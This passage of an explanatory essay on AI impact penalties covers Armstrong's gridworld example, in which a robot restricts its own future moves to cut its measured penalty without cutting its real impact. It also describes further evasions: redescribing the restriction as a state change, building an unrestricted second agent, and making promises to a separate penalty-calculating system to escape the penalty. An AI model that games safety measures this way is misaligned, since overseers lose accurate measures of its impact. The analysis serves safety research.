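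Nayebi directly rewards the agent for asking. His highest-ranked term gives the agent 1 point for waiting for a person's decision and subtracts 1 point for acting without waiting. This protects the person's authority, but the person still has to recognise which effects are harmful.

Krakovna and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably learn to avoid side effects from human oversight alone, because what it learns depends on how varied the training situations are. They suggest using an automatic penalty as the agent's starting assumption and letting human feedback correct it. This seems the most practical way to handle a case like the power plant, where a person can easily distinguish the electricity from the radiation but a general rule can't.

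### An agent that restricts its own future choices

The robot that puts the vase back is consistent, because it plans to do so from the start and never changes its mind. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Armstrong identified a different problem, in which an agent's present preferences conflict with those of its future self. He calls an agent inconsistent over time if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Others could exploit such an agent by charging it for restrictions that don't really benefit it.

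In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, which is to reach a red button. The robot doesn't want to press the red button, but it pays a penalty whenever its ability to do so changes. It has two routes:

- The short route takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red button.
- The long route takes 46 steps and never comes closer than 7 squares.

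The short route brings the reward sooner but changes the robot's access to the red button. The long route avoids coming close but delays the reward, and at one point it takes the robot 30 squares away.

Armstrong then lets the robot block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a number of turns. With the inaction baseline, the comparison robot stays at the start, 7 squares from the red button. If the discount factor is 0.9 and pressing the button is worth 1, the button's discounted value is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, from 7 squares away and 0.9³, or about 0.73, from 3 squares away. A robot 3 squares away therefore gets a penalty of 0.25, the difference between the two values. If it blocks itself for just long enough that it still needs 7 turns to reach the button, the difference is 0, and it can walk past the button without a penalty.

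The robot was never going to move south, so the restriction doesn't change its route or its effect on the world. But the restriction does change what the robot could have done, and the penalty measures that, so the robot has lowered its measured impact without lowering its actual impact.

Two days later, in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong concluded that the inconsistency comes from using a deviation measure that depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, as attainable utility and relative reachability both do. The stepwise baseline had seemed a likely cause because it restarts at every step. But the problem can arise with the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines alike, so it gives designers no reason to prefer one over another.

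A measure that compares only the two states of the world, for example by checking whether the vase is whole in each, avoids this cause. The penalty is then an ordinary reward, and the agent gains nothing by limiting its own options. This is a reason to prefer the feature lists of Armstrong and Levinstein to measures based on what the agent can do.

Armstrong notes, however, that a designer can describe the robot's restriction either as a change to its set of actions or as a change to the state of the world, for example by saying that the robot has put itself in a state where "move south" has no effect. Under the second description, the robot is technically consistent because it still has all its actions, even though some no longer work. Its behaviour is the same under both descriptions, so a formal proof of consistency doesn't rule out this kind of evasion.

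The behaviour may not always be bad. A commenter on the original post pointed out that an agent might give up general abilities it gained along the way and keep only what the task needs. That would be welcome in an agent that might otherwise become too powerful. It would be worse if the agent could lift the restriction later or built a second agent without it.

Another reader suggested having a separate system calculate the penalty as if the agent's options were unrestricted. The agent would then gain nothing by restricting itself. But if the separate system accepted messages from the agent about the agent's limits, the agent could promise never to do anything with a high penalty. If the system treated that promise as a real limit, it would leave those actions out of its calculation, and the agent would avoid the penalty without restricting itself.
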